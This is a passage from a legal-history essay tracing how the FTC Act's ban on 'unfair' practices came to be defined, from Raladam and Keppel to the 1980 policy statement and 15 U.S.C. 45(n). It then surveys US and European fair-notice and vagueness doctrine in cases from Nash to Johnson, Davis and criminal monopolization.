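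Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. Rublee later recalled that Brandeis had helped persuade President Wilson to support the clause. Brandeis objected that the Court had dismissed the case over a defect in the complaint that no party had raised, after the Commission had heard 35 witnesses over more than sixteen months. He also thought a complaint needed less detail than an indictment because the proceeding was "not punitive". The Commission could only order a company to stop, and had to ask a court to enforce the order if the company refused.

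Sutherland, who as a senator had complained that the clause laid down no standard, had meanwhile joined the Supreme Court. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1931), he wrote for the Court that the phrase could not be defined precisely and that courts would settle its meaning by a "gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion". But he held that the word "competition" required the Commission to show that the method injured competitors or threatened to.

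Raladam sold an "obesity cure" that contained dried thyroid and advertised it as safe. The Court accepted the Commission's finding that the product was generally unsafe to take without medical advice, but refused to enforce the Commission's order because the Commission had not proved that the advertisements took business from anyone. The evidence of rival products was mostly a list from the American Medical Association's files and the testimony of a witness who had bought five other treatments in Chicago drugstores.

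Three years later, *Keppel* broadened the term again. The company sold assortments of penny candy that worked as small lotteries. One box had 120 pieces at a cent each, four with a penny hidden in the wrapper. Shops near schools sold much of this candy to children, and it was smaller or of lower quality than candy sold without the gamble. The company argued that it had deceived nobody and that its competitors were free to sell similar boxes.

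The Court upheld the Commission's order. It said the Commission was not confined to practices of the kinds courts had already considered, and that judges should give weight to its view of what was unfair. The practice exploited children who could not protect themselves, the law had long condemned gambling, and many candy makers had lost sales because they refused to take part. The Court said it would be "a gross perversion of the normal meaning of the word" not to call the practice unfair. It declined to define the term, and it warned that the Commission could not necessarily ban every unethical practice. Candy makers had little reason to be surprised, since their own competitors already called the practice unscrupulous, but the ruling gave companies in other trades less guidance.

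### "Unfair or deceptive"

After *Raladam*, the Commission had to prove injury to competition even where the injury to consumers was plain. Commissioner Robert Freer complained in *The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer* (1938) that this took much of its time and money. Congress had fixed the problem a few months before he spoke. The Wheeler-Lea amendment of 1938 added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5, so the Commission no longer needed to find an injured competitor.

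Congress hardly debated these words, according to *The Folklore of Unfairness*, Herrine's history of the Commission's consumer work. It fought mainly over which agency should police food and drug advertising. The amendment did not soon change what the Commission did. The Commission had always spent much of its effort on deception, which was easy to prove and which honest businesses were happy to report. By one count, 91 percent of its orders in 1931 concerned deception. For 26 years after the amendment, the Commission usually called a practice it disliked "unfair and deceptive", so nobody had to say what "unfair" covered that "deceptive" did not.

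The Commission gave particular industries more detailed advice. From the 1920s it held conferences at which an industry's members discussed bad practices in their trade, and it then published rules, some of which set out its view of what Section 5 already required. The 1938 rules for macaroni makers, for example, forbade yellow wrappers that made noodles look as if they contained more egg than they did. Freer argued that such rules warned a dishonest seller "as to what it must not do". The rules worked because they were narrow, and nearly all of Freer's examples concern misleading descriptions of goods.

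### The cigarette criteria and the children's advertising proposal

In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Commission issued a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. To justify the rule, it had to explain what made a practice unfair, and it listed three criteria.

- The practice offends public policy, as statutes, the common law or other sources have established it.
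- It is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous".
- It causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

A practice could meet the public policy criterion even if it had not been unlawful before, as long as it came within the "penumbra" of some established concept of unfairness. Hart had used the same word six years earlier for the debatable cases around the core of a term. Because the criterion extended to the debatable cases of other broad concepts, it could not do much to narrow a word as broad as "unfair".

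Congress overrode the cigarette rule in 1965 with a milder law on package labels, and for some years the Commission rarely relied on unfairness. Its interest revived after *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), a case about a company that issued trading stamps, which shoppers collected and exchanged for goods. The Commission had ordered the company to stop suppressing businesses that let people swap stamps. The Supreme Court did not uphold the order, but it said that the Commission could consider public values beyond the antitrust laws, much as a court of equity does. It also quoted the 1964 criteria in a footnote, with apparent approval. Lower courts took the quotation as the Supreme Court's own view, and the footnote became the leading account of what "unfair" meant.

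The footnote did not explain how to combine the criteria. Beales, an economist who headed the Commission's consumer protection bureau, said in a 2003 speech that the Commission came to believe any one of them was enough. It could therefore ban a practice as contrary to public policy without asking whether the practice hurt anyone or whether consumers would miss it. One proposed rule would have made advertisers of nonprescription drugs use only the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels, on the theory that the labeling rules expressed a public policy about how to describe drugs.

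In 1969 a group of young law graduates working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the Commission of incompetence and of colluding with big business. Herrine recounts that they cited the cigarette rule as an example of what the Commission could achieve. In 1975 Congress confirmed that the Commission could write binding rules against unfair or deceptive practices.

The Commission's staff proposed its most controversial rule in 1978. It would have banned television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, and restricted advertisements for sugary foods aimed at older children. *Keppel* gave the proposal some support, since the Court had stressed that children could not protect themselves. But *Keppel* concerned a lottery, a practice that statutes had condemned for generations, and no comparable body of law treated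 advertising to children as wrong. Beales reports that the proposal relied on a charge of immorality and on general policies of protecting children. Around the same time, the Commission's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that the Commission might use the ban on unfair practices against tax cheats, polluters and employers of illegal immigrants.

The *Washington Post* called the Commission a "National Nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it for several days, and in 1980 barred it from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. Congress did not reauthorize the agency until 1994.

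Beales blames the loose standard for this backlash, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Whole industries were trying to escape the Commission's jurisdiction, and they would have objected to costly rules under any definition of "unfair". But the standard did make the Commission hard to defend. If offending public policy was enough to make a practice unfair, nobody could easily explain why the Commission should police candy lotteries but not tax evasion.

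### Three conditions

Two senators wrote to the Commission in June 1980 to ask what it thought "unfair" meant. In December, all five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed the reply now known as the Unfairness Policy Statement. They acknowledged that the uncertainty had been "honestly troublesome" for some businesses. They reviewed the FTC's existing cases and rules and tried to state what these had in common, rather than starting from theory.

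The commissioners concluded that the main question was whether a practice caused unjustified injury to consumers. They dropped the criterion of immoral or unscrupulous conduct, explaining that such conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway and that the Commission had never relied on this ground alone. Public policy would mostly serve as evidence of injury, and the Commission would rely on it heavily only if statutes, court decisions or other formal sources had clearly established it. In a few cases, a very clear policy could still be enough to find a practice unfair without separate proof of injury. They gave the example of a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts too far away for them to defend themselves.

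The statement was guidance, so a later Commission could have withdrawn it, as the Justice Department withdrew its report on Section 2 in 2009. Instead, the Commission gave it more weight by applying it in cases. In 1984, it attached the statement to its decision against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray fuel and risk an explosion. The Commission did not consider the company's silence about the danger deceptive, because accidents were so rare, but did consider it unfair, because the injuries were substantial, a warning would have cost very little, and owners had no other way to learn of the danger.

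In the same year the Commission banned several harsh terms in consumer credit contracts, but after applying the test it refused to ban clauses that make borrowers who default pay the lender's legal fees. It reasoned that a ban would harm consumers and competition more than it helped them.

In 1994 Congress wrote the test into the statute as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The Commission may now declare an act or practice unfair only if all of these conditions hold.

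1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The Commission may treat established public policies as evidence, but they may not be the "primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. This limit removed the exception that the commissioners had kept in 1980 for very clear policies. The Commission had already moved away from that exception in a 1982 letter to two senators recommending that Congress define unfairness.

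### The test applied to a termite contract

In 1988, before Congress adopted the three conditions, the federal appeals court in Atlanta decided a case involving them, *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC*. Before 1975, Orkin had sold contracts that promised lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee on 207,000 of these contracts, although nothing in them allowed an increase.

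The increase cost each customer only about seven dollars a year, according to Beales. But it brought Orkin more than $7.5 million in all, and the court agreed that a small harm to many people could count as substantial. Customers did not benefit from the higher fee, since their service was no better. They also could not reasonably have avoided paying it. Nothing in the contracts indicated that the fee might rise, so customers had no reason to choose another company at the start, and they were unlikely to find a competitor who would take over the contract at the old price. Orkin restored the old fee for some customers who complained, but this did not help those who just paid the bill.

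Orkin argued that breaking a contract, without deceiving anyone, was not the Commission's concern. The court disagreed because the test does not require deception, and it also held that the Commission did not have to show that Orkin meant to harm anyone. The decision extended Section 5 to conduct that people normally handle through private lawsuits, but Orkin could have foreseen much of the analysis by working through the conditions in the 1980 statement. A company applying the 1964 criteria would have had to guess whether commissioners would find its conduct "unscrupulous".

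Some cases are still hard under these conditions because someone has to compare harms and benefits that come in different units, such as injuries and dollars, as judges do in the last of the *Microsoft* steps. The word "substantial" is also open to interpretation, though the commissioners narrowed it in 1980 by excluding trivial and speculative harms and, in most cases, emotional ones.

### What the definition changed

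Congress has never defined "unfair methods of competition", the other half of Section 5, although the phrase has been in the statute since 1914. The Supreme Court last interpreted it in 1972, and Werden argues that its guiding principle never became clear. The Commission has since issued conflicting policy statements about it. Courts have also disagreed about the limits of the test for unfair practices, notably in the data security cases *Wyndham* and *LabMD*, but they start from the three conditions in 45(n). The meaning of an "unfair" practice shifted for decades while only agencies and courts defined it, and became fairly stable once Congress enacted a test that the Commission had already developed and applied to real cases.

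Congress probably could not have written that test in 1914. If two senators had changed their votes on Reed's first amendment, the law would have defined unfairness by its effect on other businesses. That definition is close to the limit that protected Raladam's thyroid cure, and Congress would have had to undo it later. The commissioners of 1980 could do better because they had decades of cases to learn from, including their own mistakes.

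The example is less encouraging about how long it takes to clarify a broad term and what prompts the clarification. Congress acted eighty years after the original Act, and the Commission clarified its position only after a political crisis had nearly crippled it. The test may also have stayed stable after 1994 partly because the Commission seldom used it. Beales says the Commission became so wary of unfairness in the 1990s that it sometimes stretched deception to cover conduct that was harmful but not really deceptive.

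### From order to penalty

Companies could tolerate such an unsettled term partly because the Commission could do little to them for a first mistake. Newlands told the Senate in 1914 that the bill left out "extreme penalties" because the duties under it would keep changing. *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (Averitt, 2024) describes this as a trade in which Congress gave the Commission broad discretion but limited its remedies to compensate. Congress has since strengthened those remedies, but a company must normally still go through one of the following stages before it owes a civil penalty.

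1. For a first violation of Section 5, the Commission holds a hearing and orders the company to stop. The company pays no civil penalty for what it has already done.
2. If the company breaks the order once it is final, it owes a penalty for each violation. The maximum was $5,000 in 1938 and is now more than $50,000. Before 1938 the Commission had to win three separate proceedings before anyone could punish the company at all.
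3. If the Commission has issued a binding rule against a specific unfair or deceptive practice, a company that breaks it can owe a penalty without an earlier order. The government must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances should have told it, that the rule prohibited the practice.
4. If the Commission has won a litigated case against one company, it can send the decision to others in a "notice of penalty offenses". A company that then engages in the same practice, actually knowing that it is unlawful, can owe a penalty even though it was not part of the original case. Consent orders do not count for this purpose, because nobody has ruled on the law.

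Congress added the last two routes in 1975, in an act mainly about product warranties. They apply to unfair or deceptive practices but not to unfair methods of competition.

Section 19 of the Act, which also dates from 1975, covers refunds. It lets the Commission ask a court to order compensation for consumers when a company breaks a rule. Where there is no rule, the Commission must first obtain a final order and then convince the court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This takes years, so the Commission came to rely on Section 13(b), which lets it go straight to court for a "permanent injunction". For about four decades, most judges accepted that this power included making companies give up the money they had gained.

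The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker ran a payday lending business that misled borrowers about what their loans would cost, and lower courts had ordered him and his companies to pay about $1.27 billion. The Court held that an injunction governs future conduct and does not include payment for past conduct. It noted that Congress had attached conditions to refunds in Section 19, and that those conditions would mean little if the Commission could get the same money without meeting them.

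These stages reduce the problem of fair notice because, by the time a company owes a penalty, it has usually had a more specific warning than the word "unfair", such as an order addressed to it, a published rule, or an earlier decision the Commission sent it. The Sherman Act gives companies less protection, because they can owe triple damages for a first violation. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have copied its language into their own consumer laws. Some of these laws allow private suits or penalties for a first violation, so the same broad words can be riskier for companies in state court.

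*AMG Capital* restored some of the original trade, but regardless of how much warning a company had. Tucker hardly needed a commission to tell him that misleading borrowers was wrong, yet the limit protected him as much as a company that could not have known its conduct was unfair. Section 19 separates these cases better because its test is whether a reasonable person would have recognized the dishonesty.

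The mild first step also has a drawback for the people the law is meant to protect. Orkin raised its fees in 1980, the Commission ruled against it in 1986, and the appeals court upheld the order in 1988. The order made Orkin return to the contract price, but by then many of its customers had been overpaying for years.

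## What fair notice came to require of broad laws, 1913 to the present

The Sherman Act and many other broad laws allow punishment for a first violation, so courts have had to decide how unclear such laws can be. Their decisions are hard to reconcile. Johnson (2023) argues that the Supreme Court's stated test for vagueness hardly explains which laws survive. Four early cases about competition, prices and wages are easier to explain by looking at what each law required people to estimate.

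### Turpentine, harvesters, sugar and wages

The Supreme Court's *Nash v. United States* (1913) concerned the officers of a company that traded in turpentine and rosin. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to restrain and monopolize that trade by a dozen methods, including selling below cost, trying to bribe competitors' employees and grading rosin falsely. The officers argued that *Standard Oil* had made the Sherman Act too vague to enforce as a criminal law. If the Act banned only "undue" restraints, they said, an honest man could go to prison because a jury drew the line in a different place than he had.

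Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected this argument, answering that in many areas of law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" how far he can go. For example, a driver who kills someone may be guilty of murder if he drove furiously into a crowd, but only of manslaughter if he drove negligently down a street. Holmes also noted that the Act had taken up the common law on restraint of trade. The Court reversed the convictions on a different ground, because the trial judge had let jurors convict based on any one method, including false grading, which by itself was merely cheating.

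A year later, in *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes wrote the Supreme Court opinion striking down a state competition law. Kentucky's highest court had combined several statutes and a constitutional provision into one rule that let companies act together to control prices, but not to set a price above or below the goods' "real value", meaning their market value "under fair competition, and under normal market conditions". International Harvester, which made harvesting machines, appealed its fines. It presented evidence that its prices had risen 10 to 15 percent since 1902, while materials had gone up 20 to 25 percent and labor 27.5 percent. Kentucky answered that the company could not count the higher cost of materials, because the combination had let it buy them more cheaply.

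To obey this rule, the company had to work out what its machines would have sold for if the combination had never existed, while also allowing for the combination's benefits to the public. Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that no human ingenuity could solve this problem, since nobody can say what a price would have been "in an imaginary world". The turpentine traders could at least judge how badly their actual conduct obstructed their competitors.

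In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court considered the wartime ban on "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" for necessities. Prosecutors had charged a St. Louis grocer with selling about 50 pounds of sugar for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50. The Court found that the ban forbade "no specific or definite act". It said that enforcing the ban would be like enforcing a law that punished any act harmful to the public if a judge and jury thought it unreasonable.

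The best evidence for this was a footnote on how trial judges had explained the ban. A judge in Tennessee gave a grand jury the example of a dealer who bought one lot of shoes at $8 a pair and an identical lot at $12, then sold them all at $18. The judge said the dealer was clearly profiteering on the first lot. A judge in Washington State told jurors that a seller could charge the current market value, and that what the seller had paid mattered only as evidence of that value. The dealer's sale could therefore be a crime in Tennessee and lawful in Washington. A judge in North Carolina thought a grocer could break the law even while selling at a loss.

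The Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Const. Co.* (1926) involved an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A bridge builder paid some laborers $3.20 a day. The state's labor commissioner said the current rate near the town of Cleveland was $3.60, although his own survey had found employers paying from $3 to $4.05. The Court could not tell which of these figures was the current rate or where the "locality" ended. Oklahoma's supreme court had defined the locality as the "neighborhood", which was no clearer. The contractor risked a fine or months in jail, and each day counted as a separate offense.

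George Sutherland, who as a senator had complained that the ban on unfair competition set no standard, wrote the opinion. He said a law violates due process if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how to apply it. He also tried to explain why other broad laws had survived. Some used technical words that people in the trade understood, or words with a settled common-law meaning. In others, the text or the subject supplied "a standard of some sort". He admitted that the dividing line was not always easy to state.

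Sutherland's explanation fits the Sherman Act's ban on restraint of trade better than its ban on monopolizing because, as Werden showed, "monopolize" had no common-law history as an offense. *Nash* did not directly test the word, since the trial court had struck the monopolizing count from the indictment and left only the two conspiracy counts.

### Pipes, papers and the sliding scale

In 1982, the Supreme Court drew together its scattered remarks about vagueness and explained that some kinds of law have to be clearer than others. The case, *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.*, concerned an Illinois village that required shops to buy a $150 license before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop called Flipside, which sold pipes, rolling papers and a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it, sued before the village had tried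 to fine it. The Court upheld the ordinance.

| Feature of the law | How clear it must be | The Court's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It regulates business | Less clear | The subject is often narrow, and businesses can read the law, plan ahead and ask officials what it means |
| Its penalties are civil | Less clear | The consequences of misunderstanding it are less severe |
| It requires scienter, a guilty state of mind | Less clear | The requirement makes it more likely that violators know they are doing something forbidden |
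| It threatens speech or another constitutional right | Clearer | People who are unsure of the limit avoid lawful speech too |

Flipside faced nominally civil fines of $10 to $500 a day, but the village conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal", so the Court applied a relatively strict test. The shop still lost, because it had displayed *High Times* magazine and a marijuana grower's guide near its pipes, and it sold "roach clips", which the village's guidelines specifically listed. Someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot win by arguing that the law would be unclear to somebody else.

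Flipside's experience also shows how little a business may learn by asking. When the owner asked which items needed a license, the village attorney advised him to clear a whole section of the store "for his protection", including necklaces, key chains and glove stretchers. The village had a procedure for requesting a formal interpretation, but nobody had used it for this ordinance. Village officials seemed confused about which items the ordinance covered and expected police officers to use their judgment. The Supreme Court admitted that this created a risk of discriminatory enforcement, but declined to strike down the ordinance before anyone had enforced it. It added that later regulations could narrow the doubtful parts, as they often do in economic regulation. A legislature that writes a broad business law and expects an agency to elaborate on it can therefore point to that expectation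 if someone challenges the law before it is enforced.

Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticizes the scale for relying on blunt categories. A civil penalty may bankrupt a company while a criminal fine costs it little, and a law about business may also restrict speech. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court avoided the problem of distinguishing civil from criminal laws only because the village had been candid about what kind of ordinance it had passed.

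### Intent, earlier decisions and their limits

A term that looks too vague as written can still be enforceable if people get warning of its meaning in some other way, sometimes from a requirement of intent. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of a Georgia sheriff and two other officers who had arrested a Black man, Robert Hall, and beaten him to death. They were convicted under a federal law that punished officials who "willfully" deprived a person of constitutional rights. The officers argued that nobody could know everything the law covered, because courts keep deciding new questions about those rights.

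Four justices upheld the law by reading "willfully" narrowly. An official had to intend to take away a right that the Constitution, a statute or court decisions had already made specific. The trial judge had not told the jury about this requirement, so the Court ordered a new trial, and the second jury acquitted the sheriff. The narrower reading gave officials better notice but made the law harder to enforce against a man whose conduct nobody could have thought lawful.

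The ban in *Cohen Grocery* also applied only to people who acted "willfully", but the Court still struck it down. A grocer can deliberately charge $10.07 for sugar without being able to know whether the price is unjust. In *Screws*, by contrast, the intent had to concern a right that somebody had already defined. The Congressional Research Service quotes a court that carried this reasoning further, saying that people cannot complain of a lack of notice if the law punishes only those who should have known that their conduct was unlawful. Drafters who want scienter to cure a vague term therefore need to say what the person must know.

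Earlier court decisions can also supply the warning. A jury convicted a Tennessee judge under the law at issue in *Screws* for sexually assaulting women in his chambers. An appeals court set the convictions aside, partly because the Supreme Court had never recognized the right involved in a case with "fundamentally similar" facts. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lanier* (1997) that this requirement was too strict. A law gives fair warning if the statute, "either standing alone or as construed by the courts", had made it reasonably clear at the time that the conduct was criminal.

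A court's interpretation of a statute gives no warning if it comes after the conduct. In 1960 two Black students sat down in a drugstore restaurant in Columbia, South Carolina, and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. The state's trespass law banned people from entering property after being warned not to, but South Carolina's highest court read it to cover refusing to leave. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the state court had unforeseeably broadened a clear statute and applied the new reading retroactively. If *Alcoa* had been a criminal case, the company could have made a similar argument against Judge Hand's new test, though a weaker one, because "monopolize" never had as plain a meaning as "enter".

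Courts have more freedom to narrow a law. *Skilling v. United States* (2010) involved a ban on schemes to deprive others of "the intangible right of honest services". Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, argued that nobody could tell what the phrase meant. The Court agreed that reading it broadly would raise a serious constitutional problem, so it limited the ban to bribes and kickbacks, the conduct at the center of most earlier cases. Three justices would have held the ban too vague to apply to Skilling, and objected that the majority was writing a new crime.

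The objection came up again in *Percoco v. United States* (2023), which involved the same law. A former aide to New York's governor had taken money while working on a campaign, and a jury convicted him. The trial judge had told jurors that a private citizen could owe the public honest services if he "dominated and controlled" government business and officials relied on him. The Court unanimously found this instruction too vague, and two justices added that courts could not fix the statute itself. An interpretation therefore has to meet roughly the same standard of clarity as the words it explains, and Oklahoma's "neighborhood" would have failed that standard.

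### When an agency finds a new meaning

Agencies face a related limit when they penalize someone under their own interpretation of a rule. At a plant in Georgia, General Electric cleaned old transformers with a solvent, which became contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The company distilled the solvent to recover most of it and then burned the contaminated remainder. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said its rules required burning all the solvent immediately, and fined the company $25,000.

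In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of the rules but canceled the fine. The judges asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's other public statements. It could not have, because the rules did not clearly address distillation, and even the agency's regional offices had disagreed. The court said an agency can often fix this problem by telling the company what it expects before trying to punish it.

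Under the decision, an agency may be right about what a rule means and still be unable to penalize people who had no way to know. It can apply its reading from then on, so the first company escapes a penalty but others must still follow the rule. The standard helps companies most when an agency relies on its own interpretation. In *Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court declined to apply it where judges interpreted the statute for themselves.

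*FCC v. Fox* (2012) concerned an agency that changed its guidance. Federal law bans indecent broadcasts, and under guidance the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published in 2001, it mattered whether a broadcast dwelt on or repeated the offensive material. In 2004 the FCC decided that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then found violations in three programs that had aired before the change: two Fox awards shows on which celebrities swore, and an ABC police drama that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. The FCC fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million.

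The Supreme Court set the rulings aside without dissent because the broadcasters had not received fair notice. The government argued that Fox had lost nothing because the FCC had not fined it. The justices replied that the FCC could hold the indecency finding against Fox when renewing its licenses, and that the finding could damage Fox's reputation. The FCC also cited a 1960 statement that televising nudity might break the law. The Court thought this statement too isolated to give ABC fair notice, given that the agency had declined in other cases to find brief nudity indecent.

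Guidance does not bind the public, but under *Fox* it can limit the agency that issued it. The agency can abandon a published view at any time, as long as it does not punish people for having relied on the old one. The Court did not decide whether the indecency policy violated the First Amendment, so the FCC could keep the stricter policy for future broadcasts.

### Judging an imaginary crime

The Supreme Court's most important recent vagueness cases returned to the problem that Holmes had identified in Kentucky, though they did not involve business. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after a felony conviction. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, he faced a minimum of fifteen years in prison if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The government counted his conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun as one of the three, relying on a catch-all, known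 as the residual clause, which covered any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

Under precedent, judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, rather than consider what Johnson had done with the shotgun. The Court had tried four times in nine years to explain how. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it gave up and struck down the clause for what it called "hopeless indeterminacy". Judges could not agree on what an ordinary case looked like, or on how much risk was enough.

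*Johnson* also weakened the rule that had defeated Flipside. The Court said its earlier decisions contradicted the idea that a vague law is valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct. The Congressional Research Service describes the case law on challenges to a whole statute as not entirely clear. Most challenges still concern one person's situation. One law, for example, let people possess machine guns "by or under the authority of" a police department. A court found that no reasonable officer in the position of a state police force's lead rifle instructor could tell whether a supervisor's approval was enough, so it held the law too vague as applied to him but left it in force for everyone else.

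*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to deportation. The government sought to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident with two burglary convictions, under a similar catch-all clause. Deportation is a civil matter, but the Court applied the strict standard it uses for criminal laws because the consequences are so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, questioned why civil laws should ever be held to a looser standard, since modern civil penalties can exceed those of many criminal statutes. No majority has adopted his view, but a company that expects courts to tolerate more vagueness in a civil law, based on *Hoffman Estates*, should take his objection into account.

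In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court struck down another catch-all clause, which lengthened sentences for using a gun in a "crime of violence". Prosecutors proposed to save the clause by having juries consider what the defendant actually did. The Court refused because it thought the text did not support that reading and because courts may not save a criminal law by broadening it. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Court that "a vague law is no law at all" and that only Congress may create federal crimes. Judges may still narrow a vague crime to its core under *Skilling*, but *Davis* makes it harder for them to save one by rewriting it.

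These decisions left most broad laws in place. In *Johnson* the Supreme Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct", and it quoted Holmes's line from *Nash*. A jury can decide whether a particular driver was reckless, for example, by looking at what that driver did. The law in *Johnson* was defective because it made judges estimate the danger of an imaginary crime, much as the harvester company had to estimate a price in an imaginary market.

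Federal law bars any "unlawful user" of a controlled substance from having a gun, and in *United States v. Hemani* the government applied that ban to a man who used marijuana about every other day. The Drug Policy Alliance (2026) argued in a brief that the statute was void for vagueness. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the man under the Second Amendment instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) explains. The decision leaves open how often someone must use a drug before the words "unlawful user" give fair notice.

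### Can monopolization be a crime?

Every violation of Section 2 of the Sherman Act is a felony, but the Justice Department rarely prosecutes it as one when a company acts alone. Crane (2022), in *Criminal Enforcement of Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, reviewed 2,352 antitrust actions that the Department filed from 1890 to 1979 and found 168 criminal cases that included a monopolization charge, the first in 1903 and the last in 1977. Most involved competitors fixing prices or dividing markets together, which prosecutors can charge under Section 1 without relying on the word "monopolize".

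By Crane's count, only 20 of the 168 cases concerned exclusion by what was essentially one company. He had to judge this from the facts, because almost every indictment alleged a conspiracy, and until the 1980s prosecutors could describe a company and its own officers as conspirators. He counts convictions in 12 of the 20 and failures in 8. In his table, he lists the *Kansas City Star* newspaper as not guilty and the Barrett Company as guilty, but in his case summaries he reports that the *Star* was convicted and lost its appeal, and that prosecutors dropped the charges against Barrett. Correcting both table entries would leave the totals unchanged.

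The punishments were light, and the fines in these 20 cases total about $8.6 million in 2022 dollars. In 1933 a judge sentenced two men to six months each for using threats and violence to make New York dealers buy artichokes only through their company. Crane found only one person who went to prison for nonviolent monopolization by a single company. He was a magazine wholesaler who had threatened to ruin competitors that refused to sell out to him, and he apparently served one month.

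Prosecutors held back partly because they recognized the problem of notice. In 1955 a committee advising the Attorney General recommended criminal cases only "where the law is clear and the facts reveal a flagrant offense". The Justice Department's 1979 manual warned against prosecuting where the law was confused, where the issues were new, or where prosecutors' earlier decisions had caused the confusion. In 1988 the head of the Antitrust Division said that blowing up a competitor's plant could justify a criminal case, but nonviolent conduct such as pricing or investment should not.

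All of this was guidance, and in 2022 the Department changed it. Officials announced in the spring that they would again consider criminal monopolization charges, and they revised the manual to say so. That October, Nathan Zito, who ran a paving company in Montana, pleaded guilty to attempted monopolization. He had offered a competitor $100,000 and proposed that it stop bidding on highway crack-sealing work in Montana and Wyoming, while his company would leave South Dakota and Nebraska to the competitor. The competitor never agreed and reported him to the government, so prosecutors had no agreement to charge under Section 1. In December prosecutors charged twelve people with monopolizing a cross-border shipping business in Texas, and also alleged extortion and violence.

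Zito would have had trouble claiming surprise. Dividing territory with a competitor has been a standard antitrust crime for generations, and in a 1984 civil case against American Airlines, an appeals court had ruled that an unaccepted invitation to fix prices could amount to attempted monopolization. His plea therefore gives little evidence of whether prosecutors could charge conduct common in modern civil cases, such as exclusive contracts or the acquisition of a small competitor.

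The government has a respectable argument that they could. *Nash* found no constitutional obstacle to enforcing the criminal part of the Act, and courts have since spent more than a century explaining what monopolization means. Under *Lanier*, that explanation can count as notice. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court also required prosecutors in criminal antitrust cases to prove intent, which means showing at least that the defendant knew the probable effects of the conduct. Crane notes that the same decision allows criminal cases even where a court has to apply the rule of reason.

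On the other side, a company has to know whether it has a monopoly before it can know whether Section 2 restricts it, and in both *Alcoa* and the Meta case that depended on which products the judge counted in the market. The last *Microsoft* step requires courts to weigh harm against benefit with no common unit. Showing harm to competition often requires asking how a market would have developed without the conduct, which is close to the question that no human ingenuity could answer in *International Harvester*. *Gypsum* does not remove this difficulty, because an executive can know that a contract will take sales from competitors without knowing whether a court will find it justified.

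The penalties have also grown. Holmes described the punishment in *Nash* as a fine or "a short imprisonment", when the maximum was one year. Congress raised that maximum to three years in 1974 and to ten in 2004, when it also raised the maximum corporate fine to $100 million. After *Nash*, a court would probably not strike down criminal Section 2 as a whole, but it could quite easily uphold Zito's conviction and still hold the law too vague as applied to a new kind of contract that judges had never condemned.

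### Foreseeability in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not a crime when it was committed. The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide how far this allows judges to develop the law case by case. *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned a man who raped his wife in September 1990. English common law had said for centuries that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Judges had been adding exceptions for decades, and the English Court of Appeal abandoned the rule in March 1991, six months after the offense.

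The European Court found no violation. It held that courts may gradually clarify criminal law, as long as the result is consistent with the essence of the offense and people could reasonably have foreseen it. A growing number of exceptions had narrowed the immunity, so a husband could have foreseen that it would soon disappear. The Court also stressed that rape is so plainly degrading that convicting the husband did not defeat the purpose of Article 7. That reasoning applies less well to commercial conduct, where the harm is often in dispute.

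*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is closer to business regulation. French law let only pharmacists sell medicinal products. A supermarket manager convicted of selling items like vitamin C complained that the definition of a medicinal product was too vague, and French trial courts had disagreed about similar goods. The European Court held that laws often have to use general categories and that doubt about borderline cases does not make them incompatible with Article 7. France's highest court had ruled fairly consistently, and people running a business can be expected to get legal advice and take special care in assessing the risks.

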